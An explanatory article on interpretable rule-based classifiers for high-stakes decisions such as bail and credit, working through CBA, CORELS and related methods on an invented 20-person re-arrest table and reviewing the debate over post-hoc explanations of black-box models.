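# Interpretable rule-based classifiers for high-stakes decisions: why rule-set size and coverage matter for inspection

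## What is a rule-based classifier, and why use one for high-stakes decisions?

A classifier is a program that puts each case into one of a fixed number of classes, for example a loan applicant into "will repay" or "will default". A rule-based classifier does this with if-then rules, such as "if the person has more than 3 prior offences, then predict re-arrest". Experts have written such rules by hand since the 1970s. In machine learning, an algorithm picks the rules based on records of past cases with known outcomes, and the resulting rules sometimes fit on an index card.

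Most machine learning methods were developed for problems where individual mistakes did little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) names handwriting recognition, image classification on the internet and online advertising as the field's typical early uses. It contrasts them with high-stakes decisions, where even one false positive or false negative may be unacceptable. Common examples are decisions about bail, medical treatment and credit. People accountable for such decisions have reason to want a model they can read in full. Whether they can check the model by reading it depends on how many rules it has and which cases those rules cover, and both need exact definitions.

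### Rules, support and confidence

The 20 people in this table are invented so that readers can check every figure by hand. P means more than 3 prior offences, Y means under 21, and J means has a job.

| Profile | Re-arrested | Not re-arrested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, Y, J | 1 | 0 |
| P, Y, not J | 2 | 0 |
| P, not Y, J | 1 | 1 |
| P, not Y, not J | 3 | 0 |
| not P, Y, J | 0 | 2 |
| not P, Y, not J | 2 | 1 |
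| not P, not Y, J | 0 | 5 |
| not P, not Y, not J | 0 | 2 |
| All | 9 | 11 |

A *condition* is a test on one feature, such as P or "not J". A *rule* is one or more conditions joined by "and", followed by a predicted class. A rule's *width* is the number of conditions it has. For example, "P, so re-arrested" has width 1 and "Y and not J, so re-arrested" has width 2.

Two numbers measure how well a rule fits the data. *Support* is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule's conditions and also have its class. Eight people have P, and police re-arrested 7 of them, so the support of "P, so re-arrested" is 7 of 20, or 35%. *Confidence* is the share of the cases satisfying the conditions that also have the class, which here is 7 of 8, or 87.5%. Neither number is much use without the other. For example, "P and Y, so re-arrested" has a perfect confidence of 3 out of 3, but only three people satisfy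 its conditions. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) and *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) compute support from the conditions alone, which would make the support of P 8 of 20, or 40%.

This small table allows 52 rules. A rule can require each of the three features, require its absence, or ignore it. Excluding the case that ignores all three, that gives 3³ − 1 = 26 sets of conditions, each of which can go with either class. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 1,800 sets of one or two conditions. An algorithm first gathers such rules or sets of conditions into a *candidate pool*, usually dropping those with very little support, and then selects a few. *Rule-set size* is the number of written rules in the finished classifier, so a pool of thousands may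 produce a classifier of size 5. CBA (1998) and CORELS (2017) both work this way and differ mostly in how they select from the pool.

### Reading a rule list and a rule set

A *rule list* has an order. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule that matches a case decides it. Here is one for the 20 people:

```
if P, then re-arrested
else if Y and not J, then re-arrested
else not re-arrested
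```

The last line is the *default rule*, which assigns a class to every case that no other rule matches. It does not count towards the rule set's size, which is 2 here.

The first rule classifies 8 people, 7 of them correctly, which leaves 12. In the whole table, the second rule matches 5 people and has a confidence of 4 out of 5, but the first rule has already classified 2 of those 5 because they also have P. The second rule classifies only the other 3, and 2 of those predictions are correct. A rule's confidence on its own can therefore be quite different from its accuracy inside a list. The default rule classifies the remaining 9 people correctly, which brings the list to 18 correct predictions out of 20.

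The *overlap* is the 2 people who satisfy the conditions of both rules. *Explicit coverage* is the share of cases matched by at least one rule other than the default, which here is 11 of 20, or 55%. A classifier with a default rule gives every case an answer, but 45% of these people get theirs only because no other rule matched them.

Angelino and colleagues give a real list of the same form, which CORELS learned from data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 priors, then for anyone with more than 3 priors. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. A 19-year-old man with 5 priors matches the first and third rules, and the first determines his prediction. A 40-year-old with 3 priors matches none of the rules, so the default prediction of no re-arrest applies.

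A *rule set* has no order. In Chiu's version, all the rules point to one class and are joined by "or": predict re-arrest if P, or if Y and not J. Anyone who matches neither rule gets the default. These two rules give the same 20 predictions as the list, and their overlap causes no conflict because both predict the same class. Chiu measures how compact a rule set is by adding up the widths of its rules, which gives 3 here.

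*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a wider definition, in which different rules may predict different classes. For example, a set might contain both "P, so re-arrested" and "J, so not re-arrested". These rules contradict each other for the three people who have both more than 3 priors and a job. Such a set needs a way to resolve conflicts as well as a default rule, and its reader has to know both.

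Two profiles in the table contain both outcomes: P, not Y, J (one of each) and not P, Y, not J (two and one). A classifier that uses only P, Y and J must give everyone in a profile the same prediction, so it makes at least one mistake in each of these two. The rule list above makes exactly two mistakes, so no other rule list on these features makes fewer on these 20 people. This is a small example of a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no other rule list built from the same candidates scores better on the chosen objective and training data. It doesn't show how well the list would predict outcomes for other people. CORELS produces such proofs by computer, for an objective that also penalizes each extra rule.

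### Tracing, predicting and checking

People who call a model inspectable may mean that someone can trace one of its decisions, predict what it will do with a new case, or check the whole model for faults. A classifier can be good for one of these tasks and poor for another.

Tracing means following a case to the rule that decided it. For example, a jobless 19-year-old with one prior does not satisfy P but matches "Y and not J", so the classifier predicts re-arrest. If all the rules predict the same class, tracing stays easy at almost any size. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a lender that must justify refusals but not approvals. The lender's model refuses anyone with at least 4 bad past trades, or with a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, and so on. Even with hundreds of such rules, a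 refused applicant needs to see only the one that matched. The example depends on the lender not having to justify approvals, because an approved applicant's reason is that none of the hundreds of rules matched, which takes much longer to verify.

Rule lists are harder to trace, because a rule low in the list applies only if every rule above it failed to match. Take a 30-year-old with a job and one prior, who gets the default prediction from the two-rule list. Having few priors and a job guarantees that prediction at any age, as does having few priors and being at least 21, with or without a job. Each pair of facts is a minimal reason, meaning that neither fact alone guarantees the prediction. This is easy to work out with two rules. For rule lists in general, Siala and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev that finding a minimal reason is NP-hard, which means that no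 known method is fast in every case. For rule sets, Siala and colleagues prove that the conditions of the matching rule are already a minimal reason, provided that no rules contradict each other and no condition is redundant.

Predicting means working out beforehand what the classifier will do with a new case. The technical term is *simulatability*. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes the usual test, where people try to predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. The new case can also be an altered version of an old one. If the jobless 19-year-old finds work, the prediction changes to no re-arrest, but finding work doesn't change the prediction for somebody with five priors. A reader has to keep several rules in mind at once to see this, and Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items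 at a time, give or take two.

Checking means looking for faults in the classifier as a whole, such as a condition that doesn't belong or a group of people for whom the default rule is a bad guess. The reader has to go through every rule and also think about what is missing. The two-rule list, for instance, omits the seriousness of the current charge. An omission like that is easy to notice in so short a list, but a reader would probably miss it easily among two hundred rules, so size ought to matter more for checking than for tracing.

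### The argument against explaining a model afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the makers of CORELS, published the best-known case for using readable models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She criticized a common way of dealing with *black boxes*, which are models that are either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret because a company owns them. The developer keeps the black box and fits a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. People then read the second model as an explanation of the original.

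Rudin's central claim is that explanations of a black box by a simpler model "must be wrong". If the simple model agreed with the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. So the two differ in some cases. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and the person reading it generally does not know which cases those are.

The table shows why the average can mislead. Suppose a black box makes the same 20 predictions as the two-rule list, and an analyst explains it as "re-arrested if P, otherwise not". The explanation matches the model's predictions for 17 of the 20 people, or 85%. The other three are the only people in the table who are under 21 and jobless with 3 priors or fewer, so the explanation is wrong for everyone in that group.

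A simple model can also match a black box's outputs while using different inputs. Criminal history and age correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with, so a simple model that uses race could imitate a black box that doesn't. A defendant would then be given a reason that played no part in the calculation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

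"Must be wrong" seems too strong for some explanations. It fits a simple model that stands in for the whole black box, but a statement about one decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", can be exactly true while leaving nearly everything out. Rudin separately objects that the lender rarely knows which statement of this sort to give. Several changes would usually reverse a decision, and the useful one to report is the easiest for that applicant. Some people can save money more easily than they can find a better job, while others find the job easier.

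Part of the argument is practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). Judges must also combine the score with facts outside the database, which is difficult when they cannot see what the score already includes.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something to people in the field. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and knowledge of the field, but argues that for high-stakes decisions a flawed model is worse than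 the extra work.

Rudin derives a possible mandate from these premises that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stronger mandate depends heavily on the claim about accuracy, since it would not apply where the black box performs better.

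### The reply, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

The main reply is that explanations fitted afterwards are approximations but can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that others still rely on them. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps its user. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw a map of the image regions that influenced the system. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations made users better at predicting how a model's outputs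 would change with its inputs.

This is decent evidence that an explained black box can beat an unexplained one, but it does not compare either with a readable model. For chest X-rays, it is hard to say what a short rule list would contain, since a condition on a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. The results are also mixed. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report a 2021 study in which teams did worse with explanations than without, and another in which explanations sometimes made people rely on the machine more. They also acknowledge that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation. So the reply looks strongest for prediction and for help with single decisions. It is much less useful to someone who wants to check the whole model, which is where Rudin's argument is strongest.

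Rudin's position on accuracy has become more specific. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) separates noisy problems from problems without noise. In a noisy problem, two cases can look identical in the data and still turn out differently, like the two people in the table with the profile P, not Y, J. No model can tell those two apart, however complex it is. According to Rudin, noise makes complicated models generalise worse and leaves many different models with about the same accuracy. When that collection (the "Rashomon set") is large enough, it probably contains a simple model too. This argument holds only if simple models can approximate the complex ones reasonably well. It gives reason to expect an accurate short model for many noisy problems, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. Rudin grants that very complex neural networks dominate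 vision and language, where the labels contain little noise. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin was still arguing against the need for black boxes.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about explanations of language models. It argues that methods for explaining a model after training can work in principle but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training does nothing to support them.

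Selbæk and Hammer provide the most direct recent evidence against Rudin. Across 13 real datasets, black boxes reached an average AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Selbæk and Hammer also rebuilt the black boxes' predictions from their explanations alone, and the best reconstruction scored 0.895. They conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin without settling the matter, since a measure of fidelity does not capture, for example, whether a person can contest a decision. It is unclear how far the small gap of 0.017 between the black boxes and the interpretable model carries over to rule lists, because that model could not represent interactions between features, and a rule such as "Y and not J" can. The datasets were also fixed,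 so nobody could read a model and then repair the data, which is where Rudin expects much of the benefit.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls its existence "contentious". *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports that most practitioners still prefer to explain a model after building it because they assume the trade-off is inevitable, although it need not be for tabular data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that the real drawback is the specialist work needed to build an interpretable model as accurate as the alternative. Rudin had conceded something close to this from the start.

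Some researchers now combine the two in a hybrid model, where a readable part decides some cases and passes the rest to a black box. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this to decisions about 21,574 donor kidneys, and the kidneys that the rules leave undecided go to XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. Where the method's certainty was higher, the readable rules added almost no error compared with XGBoost. Most of the extra error came from a group where certainty was lower. Coverage matters in a new way in a hybrid, because only the people whom the readable part handles get a decision that anyone can trace. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) proposes a measure of how unevenly that benefit falls across demographic groups, and warns that a hybrid can improve the overall balance of accuracy and interpretability while giving some groups far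 fewer readable decisions than others.

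## How does CBA choose and order its rules?

CBA (Classification Based on Associations) collects every rule that passes two thresholds, sorts them, and keeps a small subset as a rule list. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998) built it by combining two kinds of program, as they describe in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*. Rule learners searched for a small set of rules that predicts a class well and skipped most other rules. Association rule miners, which shops used to find products that customers buy together, listed every pattern above a chosen threshold but did not classify. Like the miners, CBA searches exhaustively, but only for rules that end in a class.

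### Filling the candidate pool

CBA needs features with a limited number of values, so numeric features such as age or income must first be split into intervals. Liu and colleagues used a 1993 method by Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani. It sorts the training cases by the feature's value, considers the points where the class changes from one case to the next, and cuts at the one that separates the classes best. It then repeats this within each part until it meets a stopping condition. The cuts then stay fixed, so if they fall at 3 and 10 prior offences, no rule can use "more than 5".

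CBA then mines rules using an adapted version of the Apriori algorithm. Newer miners can replace it without changing the later steps. In the first pass over the data, CBA counts all rules with one condition and drops those below a minimum support. In the second pass, it combines the remaining rules into rules with two conditions and counts those, and so on. Adding a condition cannot increase the number of matching cases, so CBA saves a lot of counting by not extending rules that have too little support. For each set of conditions, it keeps only the class with the highest confidence, and only if that confidence reaches a second threshold.

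Liu and colleagues set the minimum confidence at 50% and the minimum support at 1%. They found the support threshold much harder to choose. If it is too high, accurate but uncommon rules are excluded and some cases match no rule, but if it is low, the number of candidate rules becomes enormous. They capped the number of candidates in memory at 80,000, and mining reached that cap on 16 of their 26 datasets. The cap seems to have done little harm, since accuracy began to level off at about 60,000 candidates, and the rules beyond that point had many conditions.

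An optional step then prunes the pool. CBA compares each rule with the shorter versions that leave out one condition, and drops the rule if a shorter version has a lower *pessimistic error rate*. This measure, taken from the decision-tree program C4.5, raises a rule's observed error rate to allow for the small number of cases the rule matches. In the 20-person table, "P and Y, so re-arrested" is right for all 3 people it matches, and "P, so re-arrested" is right for 7 of 8. With C4.5's default setting, their pessimistic error rates are about 37% and 30%, so CBA would drop the longer rule.

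### Sorting, selecting and cutting

A pool of *m* rules has 2^*m* subsets, and each subset can go in many orders. Since *m* can exceed 10,000, CBA can't try them all, so it uses a heuristic that first sorts the pool by confidence, from highest to lowest. If two rules have the same confidence, the one with more support goes first. If their support is also equal, the one that the miner generated earlier goes first. Apriori generates short rules before long ones, so this last criterion usually favours the shorter rule.

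CBA then goes down the sorted pool once:

1. It takes the next rule and finds the remaining training cases that satisfy its conditions.
2. If the rule classifies at least one of them correctly, CBA adds it to the list and removes all the cases it matches, including those it gets wrong. Otherwise CBA skips the rule.
3. After each addition, CBA takes the most common class among the remaining cases as a provisional default. It records the total errors, which are the mistakes of the rules so far plus those the default would make.
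4. When it runs out of rules or cases, CBA finds the first point at which the total was lowest. It deletes every rule after that point and uses the default recorded there.

CBA ranks rules by their confidence on the whole training set and does not recalculate that confidence as it removes cases. Liu and colleagues also tried searching for the best rule again after each removal. This performed worse, they think because rules chosen from the remaining cases fit chance patterns in the data.

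None of these steps penalizes a long list, so CBA keeps a hundredth rule if it removes one more training error. Length matters only as a tie-breaker in step 4, where CBA chooses the earliest of several equally good stopping points.

### A run on the 20 people

Take the table of 20 people again, and allow at most two conditions per rule, with a minimum support of 10%, a minimum confidence of 50% and no pruning. There are 6 single conditions and 12 pairs, and each of these 18 yields one rule that passes both thresholds. CBA gets through the first seven before it runs out of people:

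| Rule, in sorted order | Confidence | Support | Remaining people it matches | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not P and not Y, so not re-arrested | 100% | 35% | 7 right | 4 |
| not P and J, so not re-arrested | 100% | 35% | 2 right | 2 |
| P and not J, so re-arrested | 100% | 25% | 5 right | 2 |
| P and Y, so re-arrested | 100% | 15% | 1 right | 2 |
| P, so re-arrested | 87.5% | 35% | 1 right, 1 wrong | 2 |
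| not Y and J, so not re-arrested | 85.7% | 30% | none | skipped |
| not P, so not re-arrested | 83.3% | 50% | 1 right, 2 wrong | 3 |

The top rule removes 7 people and leaves 13, of whom police re-arrested 9. The provisional default is therefore "re-arrested", which would be wrong for the other 4. The rule "not P and J" removes 2 of those 4, so the total falls to 2. The next three rules that CBA keeps don't lower it any further, and the last one raises it to 3. CBA cuts the list at the first total of 2, after two rules:

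```
if not P and not Y, then not re-arrested
else if not P and J, then not re-arrested
else re-arrested
```

This list gives the same 20 predictions as the two-rule list that began with "if P, then re-arrested", so it also makes the fewest possible mistakes. However, its explicit rules describe only people predicted not to be re-arrested, and every prediction of re-arrest comes from the default rule. A defendant with five priors would find no rule about having many priors. Explicit coverage is 9 of 20, or 45%, compared with 55% for the other list.

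Sorting by confidence can also make CBA miss a shorter list. In this run, the one-rule list "if not P, then not re-arrested, else re-arrested" makes only 3 mistakes. Someone who has to check the classifier by eye might well accept one extra mistake to halve the number of rules. CBA never considers this list because "not P" comes seventh in the order, behind narrower rules with higher confidence. CBA's best one-rule list makes 4 mistakes.

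### Speed and ties

The procedure above is the simple version, which Liu and colleagues call M1. It goes through the remaining cases again for every rule, which is slow when the data are on disk. Their faster version, M2, goes case by case, finding the highest-ranked rule that classifies each case correctly and the highest-ranked rule that misclassifies it. If the correct rule ranks higher, M2 assigns the case to it immediately. Otherwise, M2 has to check whether the wrong rule, or another rule ranked above the correct one, will classify the case.

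One such case in the table is the employed person aged 21 or over with more than 3 priors whom police did not re-arrest. The best rule that classifies this person correctly is "not Y and J", but "P" ranks higher and misclassifies them. "P" is also the best correct rule for the otherwise identical person whom police did re-arrest, so "P" remains a candidate and M2 assigns both people to it. M2 rechecks only unsettled cases, so it makes little more than one pass over the data. It reduced the average time for building a classifier from 0.39 to 0.18 seconds with the data in memory. Mining the rules took over 6 seconds, so the gain matters mainly for data on disk.

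M2 leaves the sorting unchanged, and sorting can be a weak point. Thabtah, Cowling and Hammoud (2005), in *Improving rule sorting, predictive accuracy and training time in associative classification*, mined a heart disease dataset with a minimum support of 2% and a minimum confidence of 40%. They counted 4,791 potential rules that tied on confidence, and 4,297 of those also tied on support. They describe CBA's choice among such rules as random. The 1998 paper breaks these ties by order of generation, which is repeatable but gives little reason to prefer one of two equally long rules. A reader may therefore see one condition in the list but not another that fits the data equally well.

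Thabtah and colleagues proposed MCAR, a method with more tie-breakers than CBA. It ranks rules with fewer conditions higher, then rules for the more common class, and then uses the position of the items in the data. MCAR had a lower error rate than CBA on 11 of 20 datasets and a higher one on 8. The difference is small, and MCAR also prunes differently, so better sorting may not explain all of it.

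### The 1998 results

Liu and colleagues used 26 public datasets from the University of California, Irvine, to compare CBA with C4.5rules, the version of C4.5 that turns its decision tree into rules. For each dataset, they trained on nine tenths of the data and measured errors on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. The table gives the averages and the results for five of the datasets.

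| Dataset | Class rules mined | After pruning | In the classifier | CBA error | C4.5rules error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 72 | 23 | 5 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 7,063 | 1,378 | 8 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Diabetes | 3,315 | 162 | 57 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| German credit | 69,277 | 4,561 | 172 | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| Waveforms | 9,699 | 3,396 | 386 | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| Average of all 26 | 35,140 | 2,377 | 69 | 15.8% | 16.7% |

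Pruning the pool barely affected accuracy, since the average error without it was 15.7%. Selection then kept about 3% of the rules left after pruning. The final classifiers averaged 69 rules but ranged from 5 to 386. Only four datasets produced ten rules or fewer, and half produced 46 or more. Tic-tac-toe has a simple rule set, presumably because x can win along exactly eight lines and CBA found one rule for each. The three credit datasets, which involve the kind of decision people might want to inspect, needed 142, 148 and 172 rules.

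Later work raises doubts about the comparison with C4.5. Zimmermann and De Raedt, in *CorClass*, report that Stefan Mutter could not reproduce the 1998 results in a 2004 master's thesis, either with the original program or with a new one. The differences go both ways. Mutter measured an error of 21% for CBA on a small dataset about labour contracts, where Liu and colleagues had 17%, but 25.9% on the Pima diabetes data, where they had 27.6%. Thabtah and colleagues add that the CBA program always split the data in the same way, which can make a method look more accurate than it is. When they shuffled the cases in a dataset about contact lenses, the error rose from 15% to 20%, but the dataset has only 24 cases, so the increase is about one more mistake.

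Li, Han and Pei, a separate group, provide some further support in *CMAR*. They ran the original programs on 26 datasets from the same collection, and CBA averaged 84.69% accuracy, compared with 83.34% for C4.5. CBA's advantage is probably real, but at about one percentage point it is too small to rely on for a particular dataset.

### Were the rules in the classifier meant for reading?

Liu and colleagues noticed that CBA generally produced more rules than C4.5. They wrote that this was "not a problem", because the classifier's rules only had to classify future cases, and anyone who wanted to understand the data could look in the candidate pool.

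"Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining", the paper that introduced CBA, argued that rule learners reach a small set by using preferences unrelated to what the user knows. Such a set can contain rules that make no sense to the user and omit others that would. In the paper's example from drug screening, biologists wanted to know how the colour of a sample related to its outcome. C4.5 found no rules about colour, although the data contained some, and CBA's miner found them. Other software could then search the complete pool for rules that a particular user would find understandable or interesting.

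That is a good argument if the goal is to learn about the data, but it doesn't help much with inspecting decisions. The pool for the 20 people contains the rule "Y, so re-arrested", with a confidence of 62.5%. That figure is correct for the table, but the finished list predicts no re-arrest for a 19-year-old with a job and one prior. Someone who read only the pool would wrongly expect the list to predict re-arrest. To know what the classifier does, one has to read its rules, so it matters whether there are 5 or 172.

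Surprisingly, CBA later gained a reputation for compactness. Kliegr (2017) wrote in *QCBA* that CBA "produces more comprehensible models than any of its successors". In the 2011 benchmark behind this claim, which covered 26 datasets, CBA averaged 185 rules, while two well-known successors, CPAR and CMAR, averaged 788 and 1,419. But the same benchmark includes several methods with fewer than 50 rules. One of them, FARC-HD, was more accurate than CBA (84% against 80%) with only 39 rules, although it took over 100 times as long.

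The stronger argument for CBA's readability is that one rule decides each case and every condition is either met or not. In FARC-HD, which uses fuzzy rules, a case can meet a condition to some degree. CBA's single decisions are therefore easier to trace, but that doesn't make 185 rules easier to check. Kliegr (2025) writes in *qCBA* that CBA and its relatives "often produce larger models than most other rule learners".

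### How later methods changed the size

CMAR (2001) deliberately made the rule lists longer. Li and colleagues thought it risky to classify a case using a single rule, and gave the example of a customer who has no job but is an investment immigrant with large assets abroad. The rule about joblessness predicts a low credit limit with 95% confidence. The rules about investment and foreign assets predict a high one with 93% and 91% confidence, and more cases support them. CBA would use only the joblessness rule because it comes first, while CMAR would base its prediction on all three.

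CMAR changes the selection step so that enough rules match each case. CBA removes a training case as soon as one selected rule matches it, whereas CMAR keeps the case until several selected rules have matched it. When the matching rules disagree, CMAR adds up a score for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Each rule contributes (χ²)²/max χ², where χ² measures how strongly the rule's conditions are associated with its class and max χ² is the largest value χ² could have for that rule. Dividing by max χ² keeps the scores from favoring rare classes too much. Li and colleagues admit that such a measure is hard to justify in theory and say they chose this one because it worked best in their experiments.

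CMAR's average accuracy was 85.22%, about half a point above CBA's. But someone reading a CMAR decision has to find every matching rule and do the sum, and can't point to one rule as the reason.

*CPAR* (Yin and Han, 2003) grows rules directly from the data, one condition at a time, instead of selecting them from a mined pool. If two conditions are almost equally good, CPAR grows a rule from each. When a rule covers a case, CPAR reduces the case's weight by a third instead of removing it, so later rules often cover it again. To classify a new case, CPAR picks the class whose five best matching rules have the highest average expected accuracy.

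For a rule that matches *n* cases and is right about *c* of them, the expected accuracy is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is the number of classes. This measure gives less credit than confidence does to rules that match only a few cases and are right about all of them. In the 20-person table, "P and Y, so re-arrested" scores (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) and "P, so re-arrested" scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), both 80%. CBA ranks the narrower rule higher because its confidence is higher.

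CPAR was much faster than CMAR and about as accurate, at 85.17%, but its rule sets were still large. Yin and Han report an average of 244 rules for CPAR and 305 for CMAR. RIPPER, an older rule learner that does not try to cover cases repeatedly, averaged 8 rules and 82.93% accuracy.

Kliegr's QCBA adjusts the rules of a finished classifier one by one, using the original numbers from before they were divided into intervals. It moves the limits of each interval to values that occur in the data, drops conditions that do not help, trims edges where the rule is never right, and widens the interval where this doesn't lower confidence. In Kliegr's running example, which predicts how comfortable people find the weather, one rule applied to temperatures between 25 and 30 and humidity between 40 and 60. QCBA changed these ranges to 22 to 31 and 33 to 53, which doubled the rule's support and raised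 its confidence from 60% to 75%.

Better-fitting rules match more cases, so some other rules become unnecessary. QCBA therefore repeats CBA's selection step, which reduced the average rule set on 22 datasets from 84 rules to 66 with no loss of accuracy. An optional final step cut it to 48, while average accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. The table lists the average sizes, which are safest to compare within a column because the studies used different datasets and settings.

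| Method | Liu and colleagues | Yin and Han | 2011 benchmark | Kliegr (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBA | 69 | | 185 | 84 |
| CMAR | | 305 | 1,419 | |
| CPAR | | 244 | 788 | |
| QCBA applied to CBA | | | | 48 |

QCBA can also shorten CPAR's output, by 40% on average, and it turns the voting rules into a list in which the first matching rule decides the class. In Kliegr's example with 150 iris flowers, CPAR learned 7 rules with 10 conditions, which QCBA reduced to 3 rules with one condition each, plus a default rule. Accuracy on the 50 test flowers rose from 96% to 100%, a difference of two flowers.

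In the last step of that example, QCBA removed a rule for the species *versicolor* because the default rule also predicted *versicolor*, and no rule in between would have matched the same training flowers. This shortened the classifier without changing any of its predictions on the training data. But explicit coverage fell, because flowers that used to match a written rule now get their predicted species from the default rule.

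## How does CORELS find the best short rule list, and what does it prove?

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) scores rule lists by their mistakes and length, and finds the list with the best score. CBA missed a good one-rule list for the 20 people because of its sort order. CORELS can't miss a list this way, because it searches until it has scored every list or proved that the remaining ones can't beat the best one found.

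### Bayesian rule lists

Before CORELS, *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) had already replaced CBA's sorting with a search that favours short lists. Like CBA, its method starts from a mined pool of conditions. The user then states roughly how many rules the list should have and how many tests each rule's condition should combine. These two numbers determine the *prior*, which is the probability of each possible list before anyone looks at the outcomes. The data then make lists that separate the outcomes well more probable, and the updated probability is the *posterior*.

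There are too many lists to calculate the posterior for each one, so the program takes samples. It starts with a random list and repeatedly proposes a small change: moving a rule, adding one from the pool or removing one. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior probability, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it move on from lists that no single small change would improve. Letham and colleagues then calculate the average length and rule width of the sampled lists, and report the most probable list that is close to both averages.

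They used the method to predict strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About 14% of the patients had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The pool contained around 2,200 sets of one or two conditions, and the reported list has six rules and a default. Each rule gives a risk instead of a class. For example, the risk is 58.9% for patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and 8.7% for those who match none of the six rules. The lists had an average AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂, a score that doctors calculate by hand. Fitting the model took about 21 minutes for each training set.

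Letham and colleagues also tested the method on tic-tac-toe, where it found all eight winning lines and made no mistakes. C5.0 and CART, two programs that build decision trees greedily, reached 94% and 90% accuracy. But Letham and colleagues' method had an advantage, because they had set the prior to expect eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the correct answer.

The drawback of sampling is that its output doesn't show whether it found the best list or missed a much better one. Angelino and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, designed CORELS to settle this question.

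### The score

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

```
score = training error + λ × number of rules
```

The training error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong. The user chooses λ (lambda), which the CORELS website describes as an accuracy penalty for each added rule. With λ = 0.01, adding a rule worsens the score as much as getting another 1% of the training cases wrong. For a training set of 6,217 people, a rule therefore has to prevent more than 62 mistakes to improve the score. CBA has no such penalty for added rules.

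The candidates in CORELS are sets of conditions without a class. CORELS gives each rule the most common class among the cases that match it but no earlier rule. CBA instead fixes each rule's class in advance, using the whole training set.

In the table of 20 people, each mistake adds 0.05 to the score. The best list of each size scores as follows:

| Best list of each size | Mistakes | Score | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 |
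| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default only: not re-arrested | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |
| One rule: P, so re-arrested | 3 | 0.15 + λ | 0.17 | **0.25** | 0.55 |
| Two rules: P, then Y and not J | 2 | 0.10 + 2λ | **0.14** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The rule about P prevents 6 of the 9 mistakes the default makes alone, so it is worth having as long as λ is below 6/20, or 0.30. A second rule prevents only one more, so the best list has a second rule only if λ is below 1/20, or 0.05. A third rule is never worth having, because two rules already reach the minimum of 2 mistakes.

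Several lists can tie for the best score. At λ = 0.1, "if not P, then not re-arrested, else re-arrested" also scores 0.25. When λ is below 0.05, CBA's list has the same score as the two-rule list in the table, despite its lower explicit coverage. CORELS may return either one, because the score doesn't include explicit coverage.

### How CORELS avoids scoring every list

The data on the 20 people give 18 sets of one or two conditions, which can form 1,106,821 lists of up to five rules. At λ = 0.1, CORELS can prove which list is best after scoring only 19 of them: the list with only a default rule and the 18 lists with one rule.

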